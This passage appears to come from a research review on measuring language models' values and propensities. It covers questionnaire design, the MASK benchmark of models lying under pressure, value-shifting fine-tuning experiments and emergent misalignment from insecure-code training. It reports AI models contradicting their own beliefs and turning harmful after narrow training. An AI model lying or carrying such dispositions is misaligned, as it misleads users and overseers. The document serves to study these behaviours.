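Reverse-worded items do not correct for the social desirability bias described earlier. A model that gives the more acceptable answers will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", and the formula counts this as a trait. Models may also recognise well-known questionnaires. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared models' answers to established questionnaires with the probabilities they gave to different replies to everyday queries. Items meant to measure the same trait gave consistent results only in the questionnaires,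 perhaps because models recognised the wording.

Reversing an item is harder in a forced choice between two outcomes. Meyer and colleagues treat varying the position of the options as the equivalent, so the risky lottery should be option A in some problems and option B in others. Didenko and colleagues object that moving an option changes only the presentation, while a reverse-worded item changes the meaning. Both checks are useful, because swapping the options does not reveal misreading. Rewriting the earlier example as "A court upholds a ban on torture" would expose a model that reacts to the words "ban on torture" and favours both rulings.

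GYROval illustrates the risk of keeping answer options in a fixed order. It contains 225 choices between cultural values, such as obedience and autonomy, and a model's score is the share of its answers on one chosen side. An automatic check could classify 141 of the items, and that side was option 2 in 129 of them. Suppose a model has no preference between the values but picks option 2 without reading 20% of the time. It would score about 58% on these items, while a newer model that also had no preference but always read the options would score 50%. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed after a pilot found no substantial effect, but they no longer have the pilot's details and plan to repeat part of the study in both orders.

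### Separating lies from mistakes

Many honesty tests check whether a model's statements are true, so a model can improve its score just by learning more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models contradict their own beliefs. It uses 1,500 examples, most built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

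To establish what a model believed about a claim, the researchers asked about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they also asked two related questions. They recorded a belief only if the answers were consistent. Separately, they gave the model a prompt that created pressure to say something false, for example by asking it to continue a draft that already contained falsehoods. Another language model then classified the position each reply took.

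A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and as honest if it matched. Evasive replies and cases with no consistent belief went into a separate category. Accuracy depended only on whether the belief was true. A model that believed a falsehood and repeated it under pressure therefore counted as inaccurate but honest.

Across 27 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with training compute. The honesty score, the share of examples on which a model did not lie, had a correlation of −0.60. Ren and colleagues conclude that scale makes models more accurate but not more honest.

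The negative correlation partly reflects the scoring. Small models often have no consistent belief, and the honesty score treats those cases like honest answers. The effect is visible among Meta's Llama 3 models:

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Honest | Lies | Neither | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 14% | 13% | 73% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 22% | 24% | 55% | 48% |
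| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 19% | 24% | 58% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 27% | 44% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 44% |

By the main score, the one-billion-parameter model was the most honest model tested, mainly because it seldom took a position that the researchers could compare with a belief. The last column counts only honest answers and lies. The lie rate more than triples between the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter one, but the honest share falls only from 51% to 38%.

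Ren and colleagues similarly excluded examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between honesty and computation stayed negative but became weaker. In a stricter version, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. The results support the claim that larger models were not more honest, but they are weaker evidence that those models were less honest.

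The scoring agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies agreed with their scoring 83.6% of the time. They also compared lying with stated preferences by adding 20 honest and dishonest actions to the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Models that ranked the honest actions further above the dishonest ones tended to lie less.

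MASK controls for knowledge, but other abilities can still affect its results. A model that follows instructions better may play an assigned role more faithfully and so lie more often, even if it values honesty just as much. In some examples, the prompt supplies the facts and the researchers do not ask the model what it believes, so a model that misreads the prompt might appear to lie. These examples make up 27% of the private set that Scale Labs' MASK leaderboard uses.

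That leaderboard also shows how a benchmark can become less useful for comparing generations of models. The best scores are now about 96%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% with reasoning, while the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82% with reasoning and 72% without. Newer models may really lie less, but the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested those prompts against seven models from 2024, so the prompts may suit that generation's weaknesses. This cannot fully explain the differences, because some models outside that group also score badly, including GPT-4.5 at 57%.

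Later results suggest that scale is not the main influence on the score. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an adjusted honesty score of 88.3%, while the coding model it evaluates and most others scored around 45%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods that alter a model's internal activations as it answers raised the honesty of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% without making the model larger.

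### Building the control into the item

A researcher can also design a value item so that a lack of ability rarely affects the answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues begin with the standard curve that psychometricians use for ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

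Propensities need a different curve, since more is not always better. Suppose a model must choose the best bet from $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too averse to risk takes the certain $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

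$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

$\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$ enclose the ideal band. The factor $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band, and the researchers make the slope steeper when the band is narrow. For the bets, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 succeeds every time, a model at 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and a model at 3 succeeds 4% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, a stronger propensity never lowers the success rate, and the formula becomes the standard ability curve.

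The two-sided curve alone does not separate propensity from ability, because a model that cannot calculate an average payoff may also choose badly. The researchers therefore wrote easy items, about 250 for each of four propensities. Each item has two options that match opposite biases and a third that is irrelevant or clearly worse whatever the bias.

The third option can serve as a control inside the value question. If a model picks this option only when guessing, and guesses evenly among the three options, its guessing rate is three times the share of answers that fall on the third option. A model that picks it 10% of the time would then be guessing on 30% of items. This avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, because the control and the value question share the same text.

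Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models with system prompts that told them to be biased to different degrees. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. A system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so this is good evidence that the measure responds to propensity, but it does not show that the measure is unaffected by ability. Without any such prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end, and errors in comparing the bets could have contributed to that score.

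They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They rated 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text, on how much each depended on 18 capabilities and four propensities, including the tendency to answer without knowing enough. For models with no instructed bias, adding all four propensities to the predictor raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.693. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, but 0.019 and significant when it was tested on a benchmark it had not seen. Propensities therefore add some information beyond capability, but not much on exam-like tasks.

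In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities with 8,376 forced-choice items, each including an option that is wrong for a reason unrelated to the propensity. GPT-4o wrote the items with an intended band for each, and GPT-5.1 judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. The researchers kept the items that did not match, and they have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities. Anyone using the items to compare two generations of models would need to check them first.

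### Items that work differently in different models

A questionnaire that is sound on average can still contain items that work differently in two models. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines differential item functioning as respondents from different groups having different chances of giving a particular answer to an item despite having the same level of a trait.

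The usual explanation is that the item also measures a second trait. In a simple version of the model in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025), the probability of endorsing an item is

$$P = \sigma(d + a_0\theta + a_1\eta),$$

where $\theta$ is the trait that the researcher wants to measure, $\eta$ is the unwanted trait, and $d$ sets how easy the item is to endorse. In a study of values, $\eta$ might be reading ability. Suppose two models both have $\theta = 1$, but reading ability is 0 in the older model and 2 in the newer one. With $d = 0$, $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 0.5$, the older model endorses the item 73% of the time and the newer one 88%, although their values are identical.

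To find such items, researchers compare respondents with the same estimated level of the trait. One method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts respondents into bands by total score and compares the groups' answers within each band. Another uses logistic regression to predict an answer from the total score and the group. If the group still helps predict the answer after controlling for the score, the item works differently across groups. Researchers may keep the item if the second trait is part of what they want to measure, and should remove it otherwise.

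Testing for differential item functioning requires adjusting for the level of the trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English, but does not call the differences differential item functioning because it makes no such adjustment. The answers could differ because a model expresses a different level of the trait in each language, even if the items work properly.

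These methods also need many respondents, and one model with fixed behaviour resembles a single person. A model can supply more respondents by answering in the role of many different people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used this approach with a 44-item personality questionnaire. Between pairs of models given the same demographic descriptions, 17 to 22 of the items differed in how strongly they tracked the trait they were meant to measure. This result may not apply to models' own stated preferences, because the models were imitating people, but it is a reason not to assume that an item measures the same thing in two models.

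Factual items have the same problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items in English with their versions in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems, were unexpectedly easy or hard in the other language, as were 31.8% of the MMLU items. Although these differences are between languages rather than generations of models, they show that an item with an objectively correct answer can still be an unstable control. Researchers should therefore check control items as carefully as value items.

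Differential item functioning analysis can only reveal items that depart from the rest. If a newer model understands every value item better, all the answers may shift together, and the total score will move as if the trait had changed. Factual controls can expose this, because accuracy on them should rise too. But if the newer model has learned to give more socially acceptable answers to every value item, the controls will not change and no single item will stand out.

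## What do fine-tuning experiments prove?

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers create the models they compare, whereas regressions and control items are used on existing models. Researchers train copies of one model on data that differ only in the value expressed, then measure values and capability in each copy. *Value Drifts* included a small experiment of this kind that used reversed labels. If the copies state different preferences but do equally well on capability tests, a change in capability is unlikely to explain the difference.

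### Why assign the training data?

A regression can adjust only for measured differences between models. In a fine-tuning experiment, all copies of the model start with the same weights, so any difference between them after training must come from the data or from chance, such as the order in which each copy saw its examples. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random choices.

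Assigning the data also supplies the comparison that nobody can observe between released models, because a copy trained on the other dataset shows what the other training would have produced. If $\bar Y(d)$ is the average share of occasions on which copies trained on dataset $d$ pick an outcome, the effect of replacing dataset $d_0$ with $d_1$ is

$$\bar Y(d_1) - \bar Y(d_0).$$

This is still a total effect. It approximates the direct effect only if the two sets of copies are about equally capable, which assigning the data does not guarantee. For example, if the examples in $d_1$ are badly written, the copies trained on them may read less well. Researchers therefore have to test every copy's capability, preferably against an equivalence margin.

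### Eleven mixtures of opinion

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

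The training data contained half of the questions, each rephrased in 25 ways. The questions used in training test whether a model learned the opinions in its data, and the held-out questions test whether the lean spreads to new topics. The share $p$ of examples that favoured the first group's answer ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while the prompts and the number of examples stayed the same.

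The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Training always began with demonstrations, which taught the models to reply with an option number. Some copies stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, giving five training paths. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On paths with several stages, only the last stage used the mixture under test. Earlier stages used balanced data.

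To score a copy, Liu and colleagues counted the questions on which its answer matched the first group's most common answer ($n_1$) and the second group's ($n_2$). The agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)},$$

and 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The amplification score measures how much more one-sided the copy is than its data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p, & p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p), & p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

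Suppose 60% of the examples favour Democrats, and the trained copy gives the Democratic answer to 70 questions, the Republican answer to 28 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 70/98, or 0.71, and its amplification score is 0.71 − 0.60, or 0.11.

The table shows amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The averages exclude the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures, so the highest possible average is 25.

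| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Demonstrations, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Demonstrations, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Demonstrations, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the copies were more one-sided than their data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. Although scores on uncovered questions were negative, agreement there still moved towards the group that the data favoured, mostly as $p$ went from 30% to 70%, and then levelled off. This effect was much weaker for education than for party. Depending on the model, agreement on uncovered questions, averaged over paths and mixtures, was 19 to 26 points from an even split for party and 9 to 14 points for education.

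The scoring method exaggerates the amplification. If a copy gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, it has reproduced a 60% mixture exactly, but a researcher who records only its most likely answer will see 100% agreement. When Liu and colleagues scored the full distribution of answers, amplification fell on all five paths but remained positive. It fell most after demonstrations alone. Amplification also largely disappeared when they trained the copies to write out their reasoning before answering. Even then, agreement rose with the share of examples favouring a group.

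Capability varied far less than opinion. Llama's agreement with Democrats on the covered questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies trained only on demonstrations. Its MMLU accuracy over the same range of mixtures averaged 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. But the base model scored 66.8% on MMLU, and accuracy on the math word problems of GSM8K fell from 49.7% in the base model to an average of 39.8% in the copies. Copies trained on different mixtures are therefore close to equal in capability, but none is close enough to the base model for a fair comparison with it.

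### Why eleven doses are better than two

Comparing one trained copy with its base model would also have shown a change of opinion, but that change could have had several causes, because the trained copy has also learned to reply with an option number, had more training and become worse at arithmetic. All eleven copies on a path share these changes, so they can't explain why agreement rises with $p$. Another cause could produce that pattern only if it grew or shrank along with the mixture.

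The copies' certainty about their answers did vary with the mixture. After training on demonstrations alone, they were almost certain when the data were one-sided and very uncertain when the data were balanced. But because this uncertainty peaked in the middle, it cannot explain a score that rises all the way from one end of the mixture range to the other.

A series is also much less likely to come out in the predicted order by chance. If the mixture had no effect, two copies would still do so half the time, but eleven copies would do so only about once in 40 million attempts ($11!$). A series can have a few scores out of order and still be convincing.

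The series also shows how the response varies with the mixture. A researcher who tested only the 70% and 100% mixtures on the uncovered questions would have found little difference and might have concluded that the balance of opinions in the data hardly matters.

### Did the copies learn opinions or option numbers?

A graded response is strong evidence that the data caused the change, but it doesn't show that the change was in a value, because anything the copies learned from the data would produce the same gradient. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of the answers while still numbering the options upwards from 1. In most cases the trend reversed too, with more Democratic training data leading to less agreement with Democrats, which suggests that the copies had largely learned which number to give.

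Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the response. The gap between the highest and lowest agreement scores shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after demonstrations alone, and by 0.31 to 0.60 on longer paths. Option order affects ordinary chat models too, and reversing the list changed their answers more than any other prompt variation. Still, a value is supposed to show across many situations, and a preference that reverses with the order of the list does not.

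Results on the uncovered questions do not fully answer this objection. In the religion data, the evangelical answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered questions. If the uncovered questions have a similar imbalance, a copy that had only learned to favour higher-numbered options would seem to have acquired evangelical opinions on new topics. Shuffling the options during both training and testing would prevent this.

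### Undoing a preference

If training can instil a preference, more training should be able to remove it. To test this, Liu and colleagues started with eleven copies of each base model, each trained on demonstrations with a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. They then varied the mixture in the last stage of training to find one that would bring agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of demonstrations worked for every copy, with a mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO preserved more of the old preference. Balanced data left it almost unchanged, and a copy with an extreme preference needed data in which the opposing group had a clear majority. Some copies never returned to 0.5 at any mixture:

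| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations twice | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Demonstrations, then DPO or GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| Demonstrations, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Demonstrations, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

These figures do not cleanly rank the methods. On the three-stage paths, two stages had already trained the preference into the model before the last stage trained against it. The learning rate for demonstrations was also forty times that for DPO and GRPO, so demonstrations may undo more of the earlier training because they change the weights more.

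Models with the same score can also differ in how easily their preferences change. Liu and colleagues took copies of Llama that favoured Democrats after two stages of training and grouped them by their preference after the first stage. They then tried to switch the answers to Republican ones, either by prompting the model to ignore its instructions and pick the other answer or by halving the last update to the weights.

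| Preference after the first stage | Answers switched by the prompt | Answers switched by halving the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Copies that had started out Republican resisted the prompt best, but they lost most of their Democratic answers when the researchers weakened the last stage. If a definition requires values to last, such tests provide information that an agreement score cannot.

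### Lowering one value at a time

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to change a single value while leaving the others alone in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity, and wrote 594 statements that express them. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B first rated how important each statement was to them, from 1 to 6. To lower a value in a model, the researchers changed the ratings for that value's statements to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and trained a copy of the model on the edited ratings.

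Another copy of the model was trained on the same prompts with none of the ratings changed. This control had the same practice at rating statements as the other copies, so comparing it with them isolates the effect of the altered ratings.

On statements that the copies had not seen, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 points for Falcon, 2.4 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The averages include some failures, such as Falcon's rating for hedonism, which did not fall at all.

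To see whether behaviour changed too, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A person who cares a lot about security should approve of the refusal, and one who cares little about it should side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that a high or low regard for it would suggest. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found them generally reasonable.

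The researchers compared the probabilities that the placebo copy and the value-trained copy gave to three verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, and neutral. If $\Delta_{\text{low}}$, $\Delta_{\text{high}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$ are the changes in the verdict that suits a low regard for the value, the one that suits a high regard, and the remaining one, the gain is

$$PG = \Delta_{\text{low}} - \Delta_{\text{high}} + \tfrac12\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}.$$

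When the remaining verdict is the neutral one, the last term can raise a model's score even though the model has not taken a side. A copy that moved 10 points to the neutral verdict from each of the other two would score 10 higher. Nie and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weight of zero on the remaining verdict, which removes this effect, and the pattern held.

On the seven values with enough posts, the average gain was 5.1 points for Falcon, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen. The clearest failure was conformity, where Qwen's ratings of the value's statements fell by 3.1 points on the six-point scale but its verdicts moved 3.0 points in the wrong direction. With questionnaires alone, this would have looked like a successful change of value.

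The wording of the statements explains part of the failure. Most conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the gain became positive in all three models, at 2.0 to 3.6 points. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite way turned Qwen's gain of 14.6 points into a loss of 11.8. If new wording can reverse the effect of lowering a value, the copies learned something about both the value and how people phrase it.

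Nie and colleagues also had some copies play the text games in MACHIAVELLI, which reward players for reaching goals. Copies trained to care less about achievement scored 3.1 to 9.6 points lower than the placebo across all three models. Either weaker ambition or weaker playing ability could explain the drop. Training copies to care less about power changed scores by −5.2 to +6.6 points, with no consistent direction, so training on ratings can evidently shift these scores by several points for reasons other than ambition.

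The capability check compares each original model with the average of its ten value-trained copies:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10% | 65.85% | 80.44% | 80.26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44% | 67.12% | 77.79% | 75.75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98% | 71.56% | 88.55% | 87.22% |

The losses are small compared with the changes in ratings and verdicts, but all six scores fell. Each score is an average over ten copies, so one copy could have lost much more. The check also compares the copies with the original model, whereas the verdicts were compared with the placebo copy, so it does not show whether the altered ratings reduced capability more than the extra training alone did. GSM8K scoring accepted a correct number in any format, so a copy that had become worse at following answer formats could still have scored well.

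### Side effects on other values

An experiment that changes one value may also change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained fifteen values into eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They define a value more loosely, as a trait a model can express in its text, and their list includes empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They selected answer pairs from four public preference datasets, keeping pairs where only one answer expressed the target value. They then marked that answer as preferred and trained the models with DPO.

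Fine-tuning hardly changed scores on MMLU and GSM8K, but it changed much besides the value being trained. Training for creativity also made models express innovation, and training for justice made them express fairness. Training for any of the fifteen values made models sound more empathetic and more ready to validate what users said. Models trained for honesty or empathy refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer than models trained for violence or deception.

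Two features of the design limit what these side effects prove. First, when testing for side effects, Arora and colleagues combined the training with a system prompt that told the model to express the target value, and in chat models the prompt caused most of the increase in that value. In Mistral's chat model, the target value appeared in 2.8% of texts originally, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Second, they compared the models with the originals from before fine-tuning. Empathy and validation rose whichever value was targeted, so the cause may be something common to all fifteen datasets, such as the tone of the answers. Training on a placebo dataset could have tested that.

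The datasets also differed in size, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, but size did not determine how often a value appeared in the texts. Justice had 3,590 pairs and appeared in about half of the texts, while curiosity had 15,758 and appeared in 14% at the standard training setting. The test prompts asked for writing on political issues, which give a model more opportunity to mention justice than to show curiosity.

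### Wider changes from narrow training

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change a whole set of preferences instead of one value. In *Utility Engineering*, they argue that the usual alignment methods change surface behaviour, and propose rewriting a model's utilities directly. Their target was the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated an assembly by drawing citizen profiles from US census data and collecting preferences for each profile. Retraining a model towards the assembly's preferences reduced its political bias.

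Fine-tuning a model to match an assembly's choices shows that its measured utilities can be changed on purpose. This matters for the claim that value systems emerge with scale, because it means that scale does not make those utilities permanent. But the model might have new preferences, or it might have learned to predict what such a group would choose, and a test in the same forced-choice format can't distinguish these.

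Narrow training can also have unintended effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, most clearly in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

Two comparison datasets rule out other explanations for this result. Models trained on secure code did not give the harmful answers, so training on code in general is not the cause. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not give them either, though they still learned to write flawed code, so a loss of programming skill cannot explain the harmful answers. The two insecure-code datasets differed in the apparent purpose of the code. The models that gave harmful answers seem to have generalised from giving insecure code to someone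 who had not asked for it, which is closer to a change in propensity than in ability.

### The controls an experiment needs

| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Placebo dataset of the same length and style | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| Several random seeds for each dataset | The copies differ by chance |
| New value questions, with options shuffled | The copies memorised answers or option numbers |
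| Behavioural tests | Only questionnaire answers changed |
| Capability tests on every copy, including the placebo | The copies differ in ability |

Fine-tuning results can vary noticeably with the random seed, yet researchers usually train only one copy per dataset. Liu and colleagues repeated their party experiment with three seeds, and the typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the path. With a standard deviation of $s$, two copies trained on identical data will differ by up to about $2.8s$ in 95% of cases, which is 0.03 at the low end of that range and 0.21 at the high end. Training three copies on each dataset and comparing the averages would reduce the larger figure to 0.12.

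A placebo dataset can transmit values if a language model wrote it. Liu and colleagues had Llama copies with opposite preferences act as teachers, answering sets of 5,000 ordinary questions on exam subjects, common sense or mathematics, and trained small student models on the answers. Although the data contained no opinion questions, the students moved slightly towards their teacher's views. The average gap between students of opposite teachers was between 1 and 6 points, compared with 63 points between the teachers on covered questions. The answers in a placebo dataset should therefore come from the unmodified starting model, as the ratings in Nie and colleagues' placebo did.

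### From trained copies to released models

These experiments show that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's stated preferences, and to some extent its behaviour, with little change in its benchmark scores. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a difference in preferences or behaviour between two released models must be a by-product of capability. But the experiments do not show what caused the difference in any particular case. To explain why a new model differs from its predecessor, researchers would also need to know that the two models' training data differed in the relevant way, and developers seldom publish enough information to tell.

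The size of an effect may not carry over to a developer's post-training either. That data covers many tasks, and opinions on any one subject are probably a tiny part of it. Liu and colleagues found that amplification persisted when they mixed in five times as many exam questions as opinion examples, but a real dataset could dilute the opinions far more. Developers also train values and skills at the same time, and the two may interact in ways that an experiment designed to separate them will not detect.

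Most of the experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Updating all the weights could change more of the model, including its capability. When Liu and colleagues updated all the weights of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, they found the same trend, with somewhat stronger amplification. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on using LoRA, but it is weak evidence about models many times larger.

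Like other comparisons of sibling models, fine-tuning experiments cannot reveal the values that come from pretraining. Researchers can extend the design to that stage by pretraining copies of a model on texts that differ in only one respect, such as how they portray AI systems, and then giving every copy the same post-training. This takes far more compute than training an adapter, and the texts have to match in topic, quality and difficulty, or the copies will differ in capability too.

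## What happens when capability changes and value training does not?

Fine-tuning experiments change a model's values and try to keep its capability constant. Researchers can also do the reverse, raising or lowering capability without any new value training to see whether stated preferences move. In the first section's notation, this estimates

$$P(t_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{new}}) - P(t_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{old}}),$$

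the part of the total effect that passes through capability. It was 15 of the 20 points in the example there. If preferences move in such a test, at least part of a trend with scale can arise without new value training.

No known method changes only capability. Researchers have switched models' reasoning on and off, compared models of different sizes that received the same post-training, followed models through pretraining, and trained them on skills such as mathematics.

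### Ladders of graded outcomes

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off. Ajayi and colleagues used this switch in a demanding test of coherence. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome taken from *Utility Engineering*, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession might run from a long, deep slump to a barely noticeable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. A ladder was kept only if GPT-5.5 chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time and put all seven in the intended order, and if there was no strong evidence that something besides the intended property varied between steps. The last check was lenient, since only 9 ladders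 clearly passed it and another 115 got through with inconclusive results. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

The researchers compared every step with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. That makes 4,200 questions per ladder and about 420,000 per model. For each ladder and comparison outcome, they recorded the share of trials in which the model chose each step, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The resulting curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves:

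$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7.$$

The monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that pass. Six models took the test with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
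| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

Reasoning made a large difference to all three GPT-5.4 models, but the changes in the other three models roughly cancelled out. The evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent therefore comes mostly from one developer's models.

When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, and even Nano without reasoning did so 95.8% of the time. Low scores therefore do not mean that the models answered at random or misunderstood the ladders. A model could prefer step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, yet choose step 4 more often when each is compared with an outside outcome.

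A model can also score well by being indifferent to the ladder. If it never chooses any of the seven steps over the comparison outcome, its curve is flat at zero and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat, and only 58.0% of them rose by a statistically significant amount with reasoning on. Reasoning also reduced the share of significantly rising curves in all three GPT-5.4 models, including from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano.

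Flat curves cannot explain all of Nano's improvement. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its curves passed and 76.8% rose significantly, so at least 35% did both (58.2 + 76.8 − 100). With reasoning off, only 25.3% passed, so at most 25.3% did both. For Mini and Standard, the same calculation does not settle whether flat curves could explain all of the improvement.

### Does coherence rise with scale?

Mini scored higher than the larger Standard model whether reasoning was on or off. Two small models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), also scored higher than Standard did with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from scale, contrary to the claim in *Utility Engineering*.

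The two studies measure different kinds of coherence, so both results could be right. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one noisy ranking fits choices among a fixed set of outcomes, most of them very different from one another. The ladder test uses outcomes that are nearly the same. Under the Thurstonian model, reversals are most likely between outcomes of similar utility, so a language model could rank a kayak and an asteroid strike consistently while often reversing two neighbouring steps of a ladder.

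The studies also covered different ranges of models. The earlier trend began with models that struggled to read the questions, whereas every chat model in the ladder study could order the steps well. Coherence might rise steeply at low capability and then level off. Comparing the sizes of GPT-5.4 also may not isolate the effect of scale, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make the smaller models more coherent, but they did not test this.

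Reasoning helped more on some subjects than others. In GPT-5.4 Standard, it raised the score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The paper infers that reasoning brings out an order the model already has rather than creating one. The evidence is thin because the final set contained four ladders on life and species and one on religion.

### Is reasoning only capability?

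Switching reasoning on leaves a model's weights unchanged, so comparing its answers with reasoning on and off is a good way to test whether stated preferences can shift without new value training. The comparison is less useful for testing whether a change in capability caused the shift, because switching reasoning on changes more than capability.

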